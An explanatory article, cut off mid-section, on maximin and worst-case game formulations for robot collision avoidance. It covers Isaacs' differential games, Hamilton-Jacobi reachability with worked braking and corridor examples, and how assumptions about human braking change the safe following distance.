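# Maximin objectives in safe robot control: avoiding unsafe states when a human may do the worst

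## What does it mean to plan against the worst a human might do?

A maximin objective is a rule for choosing an action when the result also depends on what someone else does. For each action it could take, the robot works out the worst result the other party could cause, then picks the action whose worst result is best. The rule comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions by parties whose choices affect one another. Engineers apply it to robots that move close to people, and their usual example is a self-driving car with a human driver in the next lane. The self-driving car controls its own brakes and steering, but it cannot predict with certainty what the human driver will do next.

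### States, actions and the unsafe set

*Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) models a robot car and a human-driven car. The state is the list of numbers that specifies the situation at one moment. In this model it has eight numbers, which are each car's two position coordinates, speed and heading angle. An action is what a driver can choose directly, here a steering angle and an acceleration. Tyres and brakes have limits, so the model includes action bounds, which are a largest steering angle and a largest acceleration or deceleration.

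The dynamics are the rules that determine the next state from the current state and a pair of actions. In this model, each car moves along its heading at its current speed, its speed changes by the acceleration it applies, and its heading turns faster when it drives faster or steers harder. The two cars take turns to act, which is a harmless simplification as long as each time step is short. The unsafe set is the set of states to avoid, which Inala and colleagues define as those where the two cars are closer together than some fixed distance.

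A state outside the unsafe set is free of collision at that moment, but a collision may already be unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If a barrier blocks the whole road 30 metres ahead, the car can still stop in time. If the barrier is only 20 metres ahead, the car will hit it at about 9 metres per second even if the driver immediately brakes as hard as possible. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), a paper that applies control engineering to generative AI, the basic problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which nothing prevents disaster. Inala and colleagues therefore assume that the two cars begin at rest and apart, rather than trying to guarantee safety from every starting point.

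A robot's braking alone determines whether it can avoid a barrier, but avoiding a person also depends on what the person may do next. The safe set is therefore the set of states from which the robot can stay out of the unsafe set whatever the human does within the assumed limits. Finding it means working out, for each state, what happens when the robot takes its best actions and the human takes the worst ones those limits allow.

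### The rule applied to one lane change

Suppose a human driver in the next lane may stay there or cut in, and the robot may keep its speed or brake. The invented figures below give the smallest gap between the two cars, in metres, over the next few seconds. A negative gap means a collision.

| Robot's action | Human stays in lane | Human cuts in | Worst case | Expected gap if a cut-in has a 1% chance |
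|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 12 | −1 | −1 | 11.87 |
| Brake | 8 | 3 | 3 | 7.95 |

A maximin robot looks along each row for the smallest gap. Keeping its speed could end at −1 metre and braking could end no lower than 3, so it brakes, and it has a guaranteed 3 metres. If $u_R$ stands for the robot's action, $u_H$ for the human's and $g$ for the gap that results, the robot solves

$$\max_{u_R}\ \min_{u_H}\ g(u_R, u_H).$$

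The maximin rule guarantees safety only when the best worst case is above zero. If braking had led to −0.5 metres after a cut-in, a maximin robot would still brake, since −0.5 is better than −1, but it could not rule out a crash.

An expected-value planner weighs each outcome by its probability. If it assigns the cut-in a 1% chance, keeping speed is worth 0.99 × 12 + 0.01 × (−1) = 11.87 metres and braking is worth 7.95 metres, so it keeps its speed. With these figures, it would brake only if it assigned the cut-in a probability above 50%.

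That seems reckless, but a defender of expected value can reasonably reply that metres are the wrong unit. A collision is far worse than a gap of −1 metre, and the planner should score it that way. With a 1% chance of a cut-in, the planner brakes once the designer scores the collision below −393. But if the estimated chance is one in ten thousand, the penalty has to be about a hundred times larger to produce the same decision. The robot's behaviour then depends on both the penalty and the probability of a rare event, and nobody can measure that probability well.

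*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons why planners of this sort cannot ensure safety by themselves. Their models of people are probabilistic, so nothing enforces safety with certainty. The models may poorly represent dangerous but unlikely events. The calculations also usually take too long for the robot to respond in time when a person does something unexpected. Inala and colleagues add that people may drive differently in a laboratory than on a street, and that a model can miss any behaviour absent from its training data. Leung and colleagues still use a probabilistic planner in their own car because it drives efficiently in ordinary traffic, but they put the worst-case calculation underneath it.

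With maximin, the designer needs no probabilities, only the dynamics and a list of everything the human might do. The robot is then guaranteed a minimum outcome on every occasion, not just on average, as long as the human does something on the list. If the human can also cut in and then brake hard, which the table leaves out, the 3 metres are no longer guaranteed. The maximin robot also brakes unnecessarily on the 99 occasions in a hundred when the human stays in lane, and it would brake just the same if the chance of the human cutting in were one in a million.

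### Isaacs and the homicidal chauffeur

The table has one move for each side, but real cars move continuously, and each driver can react to the other all the time. The mathematics for this came out of Cold War missile research. In 1948 the American mathematician Rufus Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute then working largely for the US Air Force, where his colleagues were looking for the best way for a missile to chase an aircraft. MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, an online biography, reprints recollections that every scheme they proposed failed against some manoeuvre by the target. Isaacs concluded that nobody could answer the question without also asking "what optimal evasive scheme for the aircraft?"

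He called the resulting problems differential games, in which the players steer a system whose motion obeys differential equations. His first report on them, *Games of Pursuit*, dates from November 1951. According to MacTutor, other mathematicians found the work too hard or not rigorous enough, and a journal rejected it. According to *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* (Breitner, 2003), the theory appeared only in internal RAND papers until Isaacs published his book *Differential Games* in 1965.

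One problem in the 1951 report became famous as the homicidal chauffeur. A driver in a large empty parking lot wants to run down a pedestrian. The car is faster but has a minimum turning radius, while the pedestrian can change direction at will. *The Homicidal Chauffeur* (Merz, 1971), a Stanford University report, set out to solve the game completely. The driver tries to minimise the time until the distance between them falls below a capture radius, and the pedestrian tries to maximise that time or, if possible, escape for good. After rescaling, the solution depends on only two ratios: the pedestrian's speed to the car's, and the capture radius to the car's turning radius. Even so, Merz found more than twenty different forms of solution.

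For some values of those ratios, the driver can force a capture only from starting points inside a certain boundary, and the pedestrian can stay free forever from anywhere outside it. The idea of a safe set's edge in robot control comes directly from that boundary. Merz acknowledged that, unlike in real combat, both players know their relative position exactly, move at constant speed on a flat plane, and respond without delay. Anyone who applies the method to road traffic has to deal with each of these simplifications too.

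### Why model an ordinary driver as a pursuer?

Patsko and Turova (2011), in their survey *Homicidal Chauffeur Game*, note that the model turned out to suit many applied problems. When it is applied to robots, the robot becomes the one that must avoid contact, and the human driver or cyclist becomes the pursuer. Hardly anyone thinks that the typical driver wants to crash, so treating the human as a pursuer needs a justification.

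Planning against the worst case comes from the way control engineers treat wind. An engineer designing an aircraft controller checks whether it can cope with the worst gust up to a given strength, because it can then cope with all the milder ones too. The equations treat wind as a disturbance, an input that the controller cannot choose. Leung and colleagues treat the human's steering and braking the same way. The "adversary" is therefore a way of checking every possible human behaviour at once, and does not imply that the human is malicious. If the robot can avoid a collision with a driver who is doing everything physically possible to cause one, it can also avoid a collision with a driver who drifts across the line while reading a message. The robot does not need to work out which driver it has met, and the two may look the same for the first second.

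Isaacs knew that collision avoidance can be cooperative. In the preface to his book, which MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games* reproduces, he recalls studying collisions between aircraft and between ships after a series of publicised disasters. He found that the same mathematics applied with "maximax" in place of minimax, because both sides choose to maximise their separation. In the cut-in example, maximax selects the cell where the robot keeps its speed and the human stays in lane, with 12 metres between them. Maximax is sensible if both crews follow an agreed procedure. A robot has no such agreement with a stranger in the next lane, so it will crash if it plans on maximax and the stranger cuts in.

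Three papers from 2026 still use the hostile model, for quite different tasks. *DualShield* identifies the states from which an automated car cannot prevent a collision if the human-driven car makes its worst manoeuvres. *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* treats the cyclist as the disturbance. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, robots compete against each other in a game, and the opponent is a second policy rewarded during training for driving the robot to failure.

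Researchers who assume the worst acknowledge the drawbacks. Inala and colleagues point out that a robot taking full precautions against a hostile driver would have to keep a very large distance from every car, and that in some situations no precaution would be enough. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Probabilistic Planning Frameworks* (2018), the earlier conference version of the work by Leung's group, acknowledges that absolute safety on a crowded road may not be a realistic aim. In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung, Veer and colleagues place the options on a scale from guarding against every possible policy of the other driver, which makes the robot over-cautious, to assuming a single fixed response, such as braking, which makes it over-optimistic. Most of the disagreement in this field is about where on that scale a robot should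 be.

### Two places to put the rule

So far, maximin has been the robot's objective, with the robot maximising over its own actions and the human, as its opponent, minimising. Inala and colleagues instead use maximin as the human's objective. Their human driver chooses the action that does best against the worst robot action the driver anticipates, and treats a collision as infinitely bad.

The columns of the same table show the difference. A human who stays in lane gets a gap of at least 8 metres whatever the robot does, while one who cuts in risks −1. A driver who applies maximin to the gap therefore stays in lane. A robot that can count on this may keep its speed and end up with a gap of 12 metres, whereas the robot in the earlier calculation braked. In a similar case from Inala and colleagues, a robot at an intersection crosses first because a responsible driver would brake slightly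 to let it through. If slight braking would not ensure safety, the robot stops and lets the human go first.

The words "that they anticipate" matter because a human who mispredicts the robot can still cause a collision. Suppose the human assumes the robot will brake. Cutting in then appears to leave 3 metres, which a driver in a hurry may well accept. If the robot instead keeps its speed, the two collide even though the human was trying to avoid it. A robot that relies on the human's caution therefore depends on what the human thinks the robot might do. The hostile model doesn't depend on this belief, because it already allows for every action within the bounds, including foolish ones.

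Putting maximin in the robot's objective gives a safety guarantee that holds even if the human is careless or malicious, provided the human's actions stay within the assumed limits. If the designer instead assumes that the human follows a maximin objective, the robot has more room to move in traffic, but this relies on the human really trying to avoid a crash.

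## How is the worst-case game written down and solved?

Once both drivers can steer and brake continuously, a table like the one for the lane change is no longer enough, because the best action at any moment depends on everything both could do afterwards. Control engineers instead compute a value function V, which gives each state a number. That number is the smallest distance to the unsafe set that will occur if, from that state onwards, the robot plays its best and the human plays the worst. Where V is above zero, the robot can avoid a collision whatever the human does within the assumed limits. How V changes between neighbouring states shows which action the robot should take. This method is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

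### Reducing two cars to one distance

Describing two cars on a flat plane, each with a position and a heading, takes six numbers. Whether they collide depends only on where one is relative to the other, so three numbers are enough. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) fixes one vehicle at the origin, facing along the positive $x_1$ axis. The state is then the other vehicle's distance ahead ($x_1$), its distance to the side ($x_2$) and its heading relative to the first vehicle ($x_3$). If the drivers can also accelerate and brake, the state must include both speeds, for a total of five numbers, as in the version in CMU Intent Lab's *FAQs*.

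These axes turn with the robot, so when it steers left, a car that is driving straight appears to swing to the right. If both cars drive at a constant speed $v$, and $\omega_R$ and $\omega_H$ are the turn rates that the robot and the human choose, the state changes at the rates

$$\dot x_1 = -v + v\cos x_3 + \omega_R x_2,\qquad \dot x_2 = v\sin x_3 - \omega_R x_1,\qquad \dot x_3 = \omega_H - \omega_R.$$

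In the equation for $\dot x_1$, the robot's speed brings everything ahead of it closer ($-v$). The human's speed contributes its component along the robot's axis ($v\cos x_3$). When the robot turns, anything at its side moves forwards or backwards relative to the robot ($\omega_R x_2$).

The next ingredient is a signed distance $l(x)$, which is positive outside the unsafe set, zero on its edge and negative inside. If a collision means that the two cars come within a distance $r$ of each other, then

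$$l(x) = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2} - r.$$

With $r$ = 5 metres, a car 12 metres ahead and 5 metres to the side is 13 metres away, so $l$ = 8. The relative heading does not appear in $l$ because contact counts as a collision at any angle.

Whether two cars collide is a yes-or-no question. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain that the distance turns this "game of kind" into a "game of degree", where the players compete over a number. That number, the payoff, is the smallest signed distance at any time $\tau$ between the start $t$ and the end $T$:

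$$J = \min_{t \le \tau \le T} l(x(\tau)).$$

The robot tries to maximize $J$ and the human tries to minimize it. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, note that the classical theory of differential games adds up a running cost instead of taking the minimum over time. A sum would be wrong here, since ten seconds of comfortable distance could outweigh one moment of contact. With the minimum, one contact brings $J$ to zero or below, and nothing afterwards can raise it.

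### The recursion

It is easiest to see how V works if time moves in steps. Let $f$ be the rule that gives the next state. When there is only the robot and a fixed obstacle, as with a car approaching a barrier, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) gives the formula

$$V(x) = \min\{\,l(x),\ \max_{u} V(f(x,u))\,\}.$$

The smallest distance over the whole future is either the distance now or the smallest distance from the next step on. The robot cannot change the distance now, so it chooses the action $u$ that leads to the next state with the highest value. With a human in the game, the next state also depends on the human's action, and the human picks the one that leads to the lowest value:

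$$V(x) = \min\{\,l(x),\ \max_{u_R}\ \min_{u_H}\ V(f(x,u_R,u_H))\,\}.$$

*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls this the Isaacs equation. The equation applies the maximin rule one step at a time, using V at the next state to account for everything that happens later. A planner therefore doesn't have to list every sequence of moves by both sides, a list that grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead.

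Since V appears on both sides, a computer solves the equation by repetition. It starts with $V = l$, which is correct if no time remains. Each pass then applies the formula at every state and extends the future covered by one step. V cannot rise from one pass to the next, because a longer future gives the human more chances to lower it. Once a pass leaves V unchanged at every state, V is correct for a future of any length.

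The states where V is zero or below form the backward reachable tube, and all the others form the safe set. This safe set is the largest possible under the assumed action bounds, because from any state outside it the human can respond to whatever the robot does in a way that leads to an unsafe state.

### A game small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a robot car is following a human-driven car. The state is the gap $g$ in metres and the closing speed $c$ in metres per step, which can be 0, 1 or 2. In each step, the robot can brake to reduce $c$ by 0, 1 or 2, and the human can brake to raise $c$ by 1 or leave it unchanged. Both changes are added to $c$, and a result below 0 is set to 0, while a result above 2 is set to 2. The gap then shrinks by the new closing speed. A gap of zero or less is a collision, so $l = g$.

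The calculation starts with V equal to the gap in every state. If the closing speed is 0 or 1, full braking brings it to 0 even when the human adds 1, because 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The gap never shrinks, so V stays equal to $g$. From a closing speed of 2, full braking gets it down to 0 if the human does nothing but only to 1 if the human brakes, which costs 1 metre. Any weaker braking lets the human take 2 metres in that step alone. The best worst case is therefore $g - 1$. A second pass gives the same numbers, and the game is solved:

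| Gap | V at closing speed 0 | V at closing speed 1 | V at closing speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The only state with a positive gap that is already lost has a gap of 1 metre and a closing speed of 2. If the human brakes, even full braking by the robot leaves a closing speed of 1, so the gap falls to zero. For larger gaps, V is positive at every closing speed.

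The table below shows the recursion for one state, with a gap of 3 and a closing speed of 2. Each cell gives the next state as (gap, closing speed), followed by its value.

| Robot's change to closing speed | Human adds 0 | Human adds 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (3, 0), V = 3 | (2, 1), V = 2 | 2 |
| −1 | (2, 1), V = 2 | (1, 2), V = 0 | 0 |
| 0 | (1, 2), V = 0 | (1, 2), V = 0 | 0 |

Full braking has the best worst case, so $V(3,2) = \min\{3, 2\} = 2$. If both sides then follow the table, the gap falls to 2 metres and stays there.

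The table also shows how long the robot can wait before braking. At a gap of 4 and a closing speed of 2, it can do nothing for one step, since the next state, (2, 2), still has a value of 1. At a gap of 3 and the same speed, it has to brake fully at once, because anything less lets the human force the state to (1, 2). A robot that considered only the gap might not react at 3 metres.

### From steps to continuous motion

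Real cars do not move in steps, so the next move is to make the step shorter and shorter. Chen (2019), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis I*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the calculation. Let $f$ now stand for the rate at which the state changes, as in the equations for the two cars. After a short time $\delta$ the state has moved from $x$ to about $x + \delta f$, and the value there is approximately

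$$V(x,t) + \delta\left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \nabla V\cdot f(x,u_R,u_H)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ lists how quickly V rises as each number in the state increases. The product $\nabla V\cdot f$ is therefore the rate at which the motion of the cars raises or lowers V. Putting this into the recursion, subtracting $V(x,t)$ and letting $\delta$ shrink to zero gives

$$\min\left\{\,l(x) - V(x,t),\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u_R}\min_{u_H}\nabla V\cdot f(x,u_R,u_H)\right\} = 0,\qquad V(x,T) = l(x).$$

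This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation written as a variational inequality. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) uses such an inequality to find safe sets for robots that are still learning how to move.

When the smaller of two quantities is zero, neither is negative and at least one is zero. The quantity $l - V$ cannot be negative because the smallest distance over the future can't exceed the distance now. If V is below $l$, the closest approach is still to come, and the other quantity must be zero. V then stays constant as long as both sides play their best. In the braking game, for example, best play from (3, 2) leads to (2, 1), and both states have a value of 2. If V equals $l$, the cars are at their closest now, and V may rise as they separate.

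The condition $V(x,T) = l(x)$ covers the case where no time remains. A solver begins there and works backwards in time, and the tube grows out of the unsafe set as it does so. (A forward reachable set grows the other way, from where an agent is now to everywhere it could be later.)

V often has creases, where its gradient does not exist. If the human is coming straight at the robot, for example, swerving left and swerving right may be equally good, and the slope of V then changes abruptly between the states where left is better and those where right is better. Ordinary calculus cannot handle an equation whose solution has creases, so mathematicians use a generalised kind of solution, the viscosity solution, which allows creases and still picks out a single function. Margellos and Lygeros (2009) prove in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* that the value function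 is the only viscosity solution of an inequality like the one above, for games where a vehicle has to reach a goal as well as avoid an obstacle. Their controller minimises and their disturbance maximises, so a reader who wants the pure avoidance game has to swap the two.

Once V is available, the robot's best evasive action is the one that achieves the maximum:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R}\ \min_{u_H}\ \nabla V\cdot f(x,u_R,u_H).$$

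For the two cars at constant speed this needs almost no calculation. Write $p_1, p_2, p_3$ for the three entries of $\nabla V$. Collecting everything in $\nabla V\cdot f$ that contains the robot's turn rate leaves

$$\omega_R\,(p_1 x_2 - p_2 x_1 - p_3),$$

so the robot turns as hard as it can to the left if the bracket is positive and as hard as it can to the right if it is negative. The human's turn rate appears only in $\omega_H\, p_3$, and the worst-case human turns fully in whichever direction makes that product negative. When the cars can also change speed, the robot accelerates fully if V rises with its speed and brakes fully if V falls with it. The rules that CMU Intent Lab print for this five-number version have the robot minimising, although the formula at the top of the same page has it maximising. Anyone who copies them for collision avoidance has to reverse every sign, or the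 robot will steer into the other car.

### Who commits first?

In both the recursion and the equation, the maximum over the robot's actions is outside the minimum over the human's. This order can matter a great deal. Suppose a delivery robot and a pedestrian are moving towards each other along a wide corridor, and each must pick the corridor's left or right side. If they pick the same side, they collide, with a clearance of 0. If they pick opposite sides, they pass 3 metres apart.

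If the robot has to commit first, a worst-case pedestrian picks the same side, and the clearance is 0 whichever side the robot chose. If the pedestrian commits first, the robot takes the other side and gets 3 metres:

$$\max_{u_R}\min_{u_H} J = 0,\qquad \min_{u_H}\max_{u_R} J = 3.$$

The recursion has the robot commit first, so it computes the smaller of the game's two possible values, which game theorists call the lower value. *MAGICS* (2024) describes this order as giving an "instantaneous informational advantage" to the disturbance, the player trying to cause a collision. Designers choose this order deliberately because, as Mitchell and colleagues put it, they usually prefer to make the set of unsafe states too large rather than too small.

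The designer still has to decide how large that advantage should be. If the robot had to announce its whole plan at the start, the human could choose the worst response to the entire plan. Chen calls this open-loop version easy to compute but conservative and unrealistic, since a real robot would react to what it saw. In a closed-loop game, it would be just as unrealistic for the human to know the robot's future actions. Most work in the field uses non-anticipative strategies, in which the human may respond to everything the robot has done up to and including the present. Formally, if two of the robot's courses of action are identical up to some time, the human's responses to them must also be identical up to that time.

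No real pedestrian can react to a steering command the instant the robot issues it. Bansal and colleagues explain that the model does not require this ability, because some human action will be the worst reply to the robot's choice, and a person could take that action by accident.

Mitchell and colleagues say that state feedback, where each side sees the current state but not the other's current action, might model the systems they care about more accurately. They use non-anticipative strategies instead because these lead more easily to a differential equation. The substitution is safe because it can only lower V, which can only enlarge the tube.

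For cars, the advantage of moving second disappears. The corridor example shows why if the robot and the pedestrian can correct their course as they walk. Each can move 1.5 metres sideways in total, in a hundred steps of 1.5 centimetres, and both see where the other is after every step. If the pedestrian moves second in each step, the pedestrian copies the robot every time and the clearance is 0. If the robot moves second, it gains 3 centimetres on the first step. After that, the pedestrian moves towards it as fast as it moves away, so they end up 3 centimetres apart. The order of play changed the clearance by 3 metres when there was one big decision, but now changes it by only 3 centimetres, and shorter steps would reduce the difference further. The robot loses most of its advantage because the 3 metres it could gain by waiting came entirely from the pedestrian's inability to correct a mistake.

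In continuous time, the general requirement is Isaacs' condition. For every state $x$ and every possible gradient $p$,

$$\max_{u_R}\min_{u_H}\ p\cdot f(x,u_R,u_H) = \min_{u_H}\max_{u_R}\ p\cdot f(x,u_R,u_H).$$

The condition holds whenever the dynamics $f$ are a sum of terms that each depend on at most one player's input. The product $p\cdot f$ is then a sum of the same kind. The robot maximises the terms that contain its input, and the human minimises the terms that contain theirs. Neither choice affects the other player's terms, so it makes no difference who goes first. The two cars meet the condition because each steering wheel turns only one car, so no term in the equations for $\dot x_1$, $\dot x_2$ and $\dot x_3$ contains both $\omega_R$ and $\omega_H$.

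In the corridor game with one big decision, the order of the choices matters even though the inputs are separate. The clearance is the size of the difference between the two positions, so it is zero when the walkers are level and rises on either side. Because of that bend at zero, the effects of the two choices can't simply be added over a jump of 3 metres. Over an instant, V changes at the rate $\nabla V\cdot f$, which is a plain sum. A designer who works in time steps therefore can't assume that the order is harmless just because the inputs are separate. It happens to be harmless in the braking game, where at a closing speed of 2 the robot's best move is to brake fully and the human's is to brake too, whatever the other does.

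The gap can also exist in continuous time if the inputs multiply. For example, if a system's rate of change is $u_R u_H$ and each input can only be −1 or +1, whoever chooses second decides the sign. The maximin rate is therefore −1 and the minimax rate is +1.

### Reading "there is" and "for all"

Papers usually define the backward reachable tube in logical terms. A state belongs to the tube if there is a human policy such that, for all robot policies, the system enters the unsafe set at some time within the horizon. The human's "policy" here is a strategy, a rule that assigns a response to each thing the robot might do, so it can react to the robot's action even though the definition mentions the robot later. Mitchell (2020), in *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution*, warns against the natural reading that the human chooses first and the robot then picks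 its best reply, which would give the robot the advantage.

The corridor makes the difference concrete. The pedestrian has only two actions, left and right, but four strategies:

| Pedestrian's strategy | Clearance if robot goes left | Clearance if robot goes right | Best the robot can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Always right | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Same side as the robot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
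| Opposite side to the robot | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Whether a pedestrian policy can cause a collision for every robot action depends on whether "policy" means an action or a strategy. No single action does, but the strategy "same side as the robot" does. The smallest number in the last column is 0, which equals the maximin over plain actions, not the minimax. For this reason, papers often write the value function with a minimum over human strategies outside a maximum over robot actions, which agrees with the differential equation for the same V even though that equation has the maximum outside. Chen points out the reversal at the step in the derivation where optimisation over whole strategies becomes optimisation over single actions.

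The quantifiers also depend on the purpose of the calculation. If the robot must reach a goal despite the human, the designer computes the states where, for all human strategies, there is a robot action that gets it there. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb for sets of states that lead to a target: the player attached to "there is" in the definition minimises the distance to the target, and the player attached to "for all" maximises it. If the target is a set of crash states, a designer who uses the reaching version by mistake will compute the states from which the robot can force a crash.

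According to Hirsch and colleagues, if V is above zero, then for every human strategy the robot has a course of action that avoids a collision. If V is below zero, some human strategy causes a collision whatever the robot does. They leave V = 0 undecided, and it is sensible to count it as unsafe. The guarantee for positive V is limited because the course of action that works may differ for each human strategy, and the robot doesn't know which strategy it is facing. According to Mitchell, separate inputs also help here because each player's best action at any moment then does not depend on the other's action at that moment, so the robot can act on the current state alone.

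### The game of two identical vehicles

Mitchell and colleagues supplied the theorem that connects the equation to the tube. They set the end of the game at time zero, so the game starts at some negative time $t$, and they write the equation as

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\{0,\ \max_{u_R}\min_{u_H}\nabla V\cdot f(x,u_R,u_H)\} = 0,\qquad V(x,0) = l(x).$$

According to the theorem, the states where the viscosity solution $V(x,t)$ is zero or below are exactly those from which the human can force a collision within the remaining time. Both players' action sets must be closed and bounded. The dynamics must be bounded and continuous, with a limit on how sharply they vary with the state. The unsafe set must include its boundary and be described by a bounded function $l$ that has no jumps or infinitely steep slopes. The theorem allows unsafe sets with complicated shapes and nonlinear dynamics.

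The game also places no limit on how fast an input can change, so the human may go from full left to full right instantly. Designers sometimes give the opponent control of other unknowns, such as a physical parameter of the vehicle. Mitchell and colleagues accept that this may be too pessimistic for a quantity that stays constant or changes slowly, because in the game it can also change instantly.

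The proof starts from a simpler game in which only the distance at the final moment counts, so the robot could drive through the unsafe set without penalty if it got out before time ran out. Mitchell and colleagues prevent this by giving the human an extra control, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the speed of the whole system. The human can set it to 0 as soon as a collision occurs, which freezes the system there until the end. The "min with 0" in the equation comes from this extra control. Mitchell later reported that Andre Platzer had found a circular step in the published proof. The version in Mitchell's doctoral thesis avoids the problem by proving a slightly weaker result, with a strict inequality. The change affects only the exact edge of the tube, where a cautious designer would not want to operate anyway.

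Mitchell and colleagues tested their software on the game of two identical cars because Merz had solved it in 1972, which gave them a known answer to check against. The game resembles the homicidal chauffeur, except that the pursuer (here the human) and the evader (the robot) drive the same kind of car. Both drive at constant speed and choose only how fast to turn, so the three equations for $\dot x_1$, $\dot x_2$ and $\dot x_3$ describe the game completely.

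*Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets* (Mitchell, 2004) sets both speeds to 5, both turn rates between −1 and +1, and the collision radius to 5 for this test. The report gives no units, but in metres and seconds these would be cars moving at 18 km/h that can turn up to 57 degrees a second. Their minimum turning radius would be 5 metres, the same as the collision radius. The tube stops growing after about 2.6 time units. From a state outside the final tube, the human cannot force a collision, however long the chase goes on.

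In a three-dimensional plot with relative heading as the vertical axis, the unsafe set is an upright cylinder, because a collision doesn't depend on heading. The tube contains the cylinder and bulges out in front of the evader. At a fixed heading, the back of the tube's cross-section is half of the cylinder's circle, and two curves run from the ends of that half-circle to a point in front. Across headings, these points form a sharp edge along the bulge. The tube is not convex, so a straight line between two states in the tube can pass through safe ones.

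The size of the bulge depends strongly on heading. Mitchell's 2020 version of the game uses a speed of 1, a turn rate of up to 1 and a collision radius of 0.5. When both cars point the same way, there is no bulge, because the evader can copy each turn the pursuer makes, keeping the cars parallel and the distance between them constant. When the cars face each other, the tube reaches about 2.9 units ahead of the evader, nearly six times the collision radius. A robot that kept the same distance from every car would therefore stay much farther than necessary from cars pointing the same way or get too close to cars facing it.

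At the sharp edge, the evader can escape equally well to the left or the right. This creates a crease in V, which makes the viscosity solution necessary and is where the numerical errors are largest. Mitchell compared the computed V with Merz's solution at about 240,000 points on the true surface of the tube, where V should be zero. On a grid of roughly 1.6 million states, with a collision radius of 5, V was off by 0.003 on average and by 0.24 at worst, slightly more than the width of one grid cell. A simpler and faster numerical scheme had errors of more than two cells because it rounded off the edge.

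These errors can go in either direction. Mitchell and colleagues say their method aims for the most accurate approximation and does not guarantee that the computed tube contains the true one. The theorem is about the exact solution, but a computed tube may leave out a thin layer of unsafe states. For the guarantee to hold for the computed tube, a designer has to add a margin larger than the error, for instance by enlarging the collision radius. A finer grid reduces the error, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state.

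Mitchell and colleagues also tried the game on air traffic, where controllers have to keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart. They set up two games for each pair of aircraft, with each aircraft as the pursuer in one of them, and raised an alarm if either was inside the other's tube. In about 1,600 examples from the control centre that covers northern California and Nevada, the method caught every potential conflict and gave three false alarms. False alarms were rare even though the model assumes a hostile pilot, because airliners turn slowly and normally fly many miles apart, so few of them enter another's tube. Cars in neighbouring lanes drive within a few metres of each other, so the same method would probably give more false alarms on the road.

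## How does the assumption about the human change which states are safe?

The game in the previous section takes the action bounds as given, but a designer has to choose them. If the designer assumes that the human can brake harder or turn faster, some states drop out of the safe set, even though the robot and the road are the same. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to a rule-based approach to driving safety, states that no method can ensure future safety without some assumption about other vehicles. Car following is a simple example because the effect of each assumption can be calculated from the formula for stopping distance alone.

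### The gap behind a braking car

A robot follows a human-driven car along a straight road. Both travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), neither can change lanes, and the robot can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared. The worst the human can do is brake as hard as possible straight away, and the robot's best response is to do the same.

A car with speed $v$ and braking rate $b$ stops after $v^2/2b$ metres, which is 33.3 metres for the robot. If the human brakes at least as hard as the robot, the human's car is never the faster of the two. The gap then shrinks until the robot has stopped, so the smallest gap is the final one. With $b_R$ and $b_H$ for the two braking rates and $t_d$ for the robot's reaction delay, the robot needs a starting gap of more than

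$$\frac{v^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{b_R}-\frac{1}{b_H}\right) + v\,t_d .$$

The value function V is the actual gap minus this amount.

| Human's hardest braking (m/s²) | Human's stopping distance (m) | Gap needed with no delay (m) | Gap needed with a 0.5 s delay (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33.3 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | 25 | 8.3 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 20 | 13.3 | 23.3 |

Under the assumptions in the first row, a robot with equal brakes and no delay could drive almost bumper to bumper at 72 km/h. Real robots, however, take time to detect braking and respond. With a half-second delay, the robot travels 10 metres before it begins to slow, whatever the human's brakes are like.

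Assuming that the human can brake at 10 instead of 6 adds more to the distance the robot needs than any other assumption in the table, 13.3 metres compared with 10 for the delay. Going from 6 to 8 adds 8.3 metres and going from 8 to 10 adds only 5, because each increase in braking shortens the human's stopping distance by less. Even if the human's car could stop instantly, the robot would need only 33.3 metres plus the 10 for the delay.

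Below 15 metres per second (54 km/h) the order reverses, and the half-second delay adds more distance than the difference between a human who brakes at 6 m/s² and one who brakes at 10 m/s². This is because the distance added by the delay grows in proportion to speed, while the distance added by harder braking grows with the square of speed.

### Control authority and the time horizon

Control authority is how strongly one agent's actions can change the joint motion, compared with the other agent's. In the table, the human has more control authority, but the robot needs only a limited gap because the human's car soon stops and can then do no more harm.

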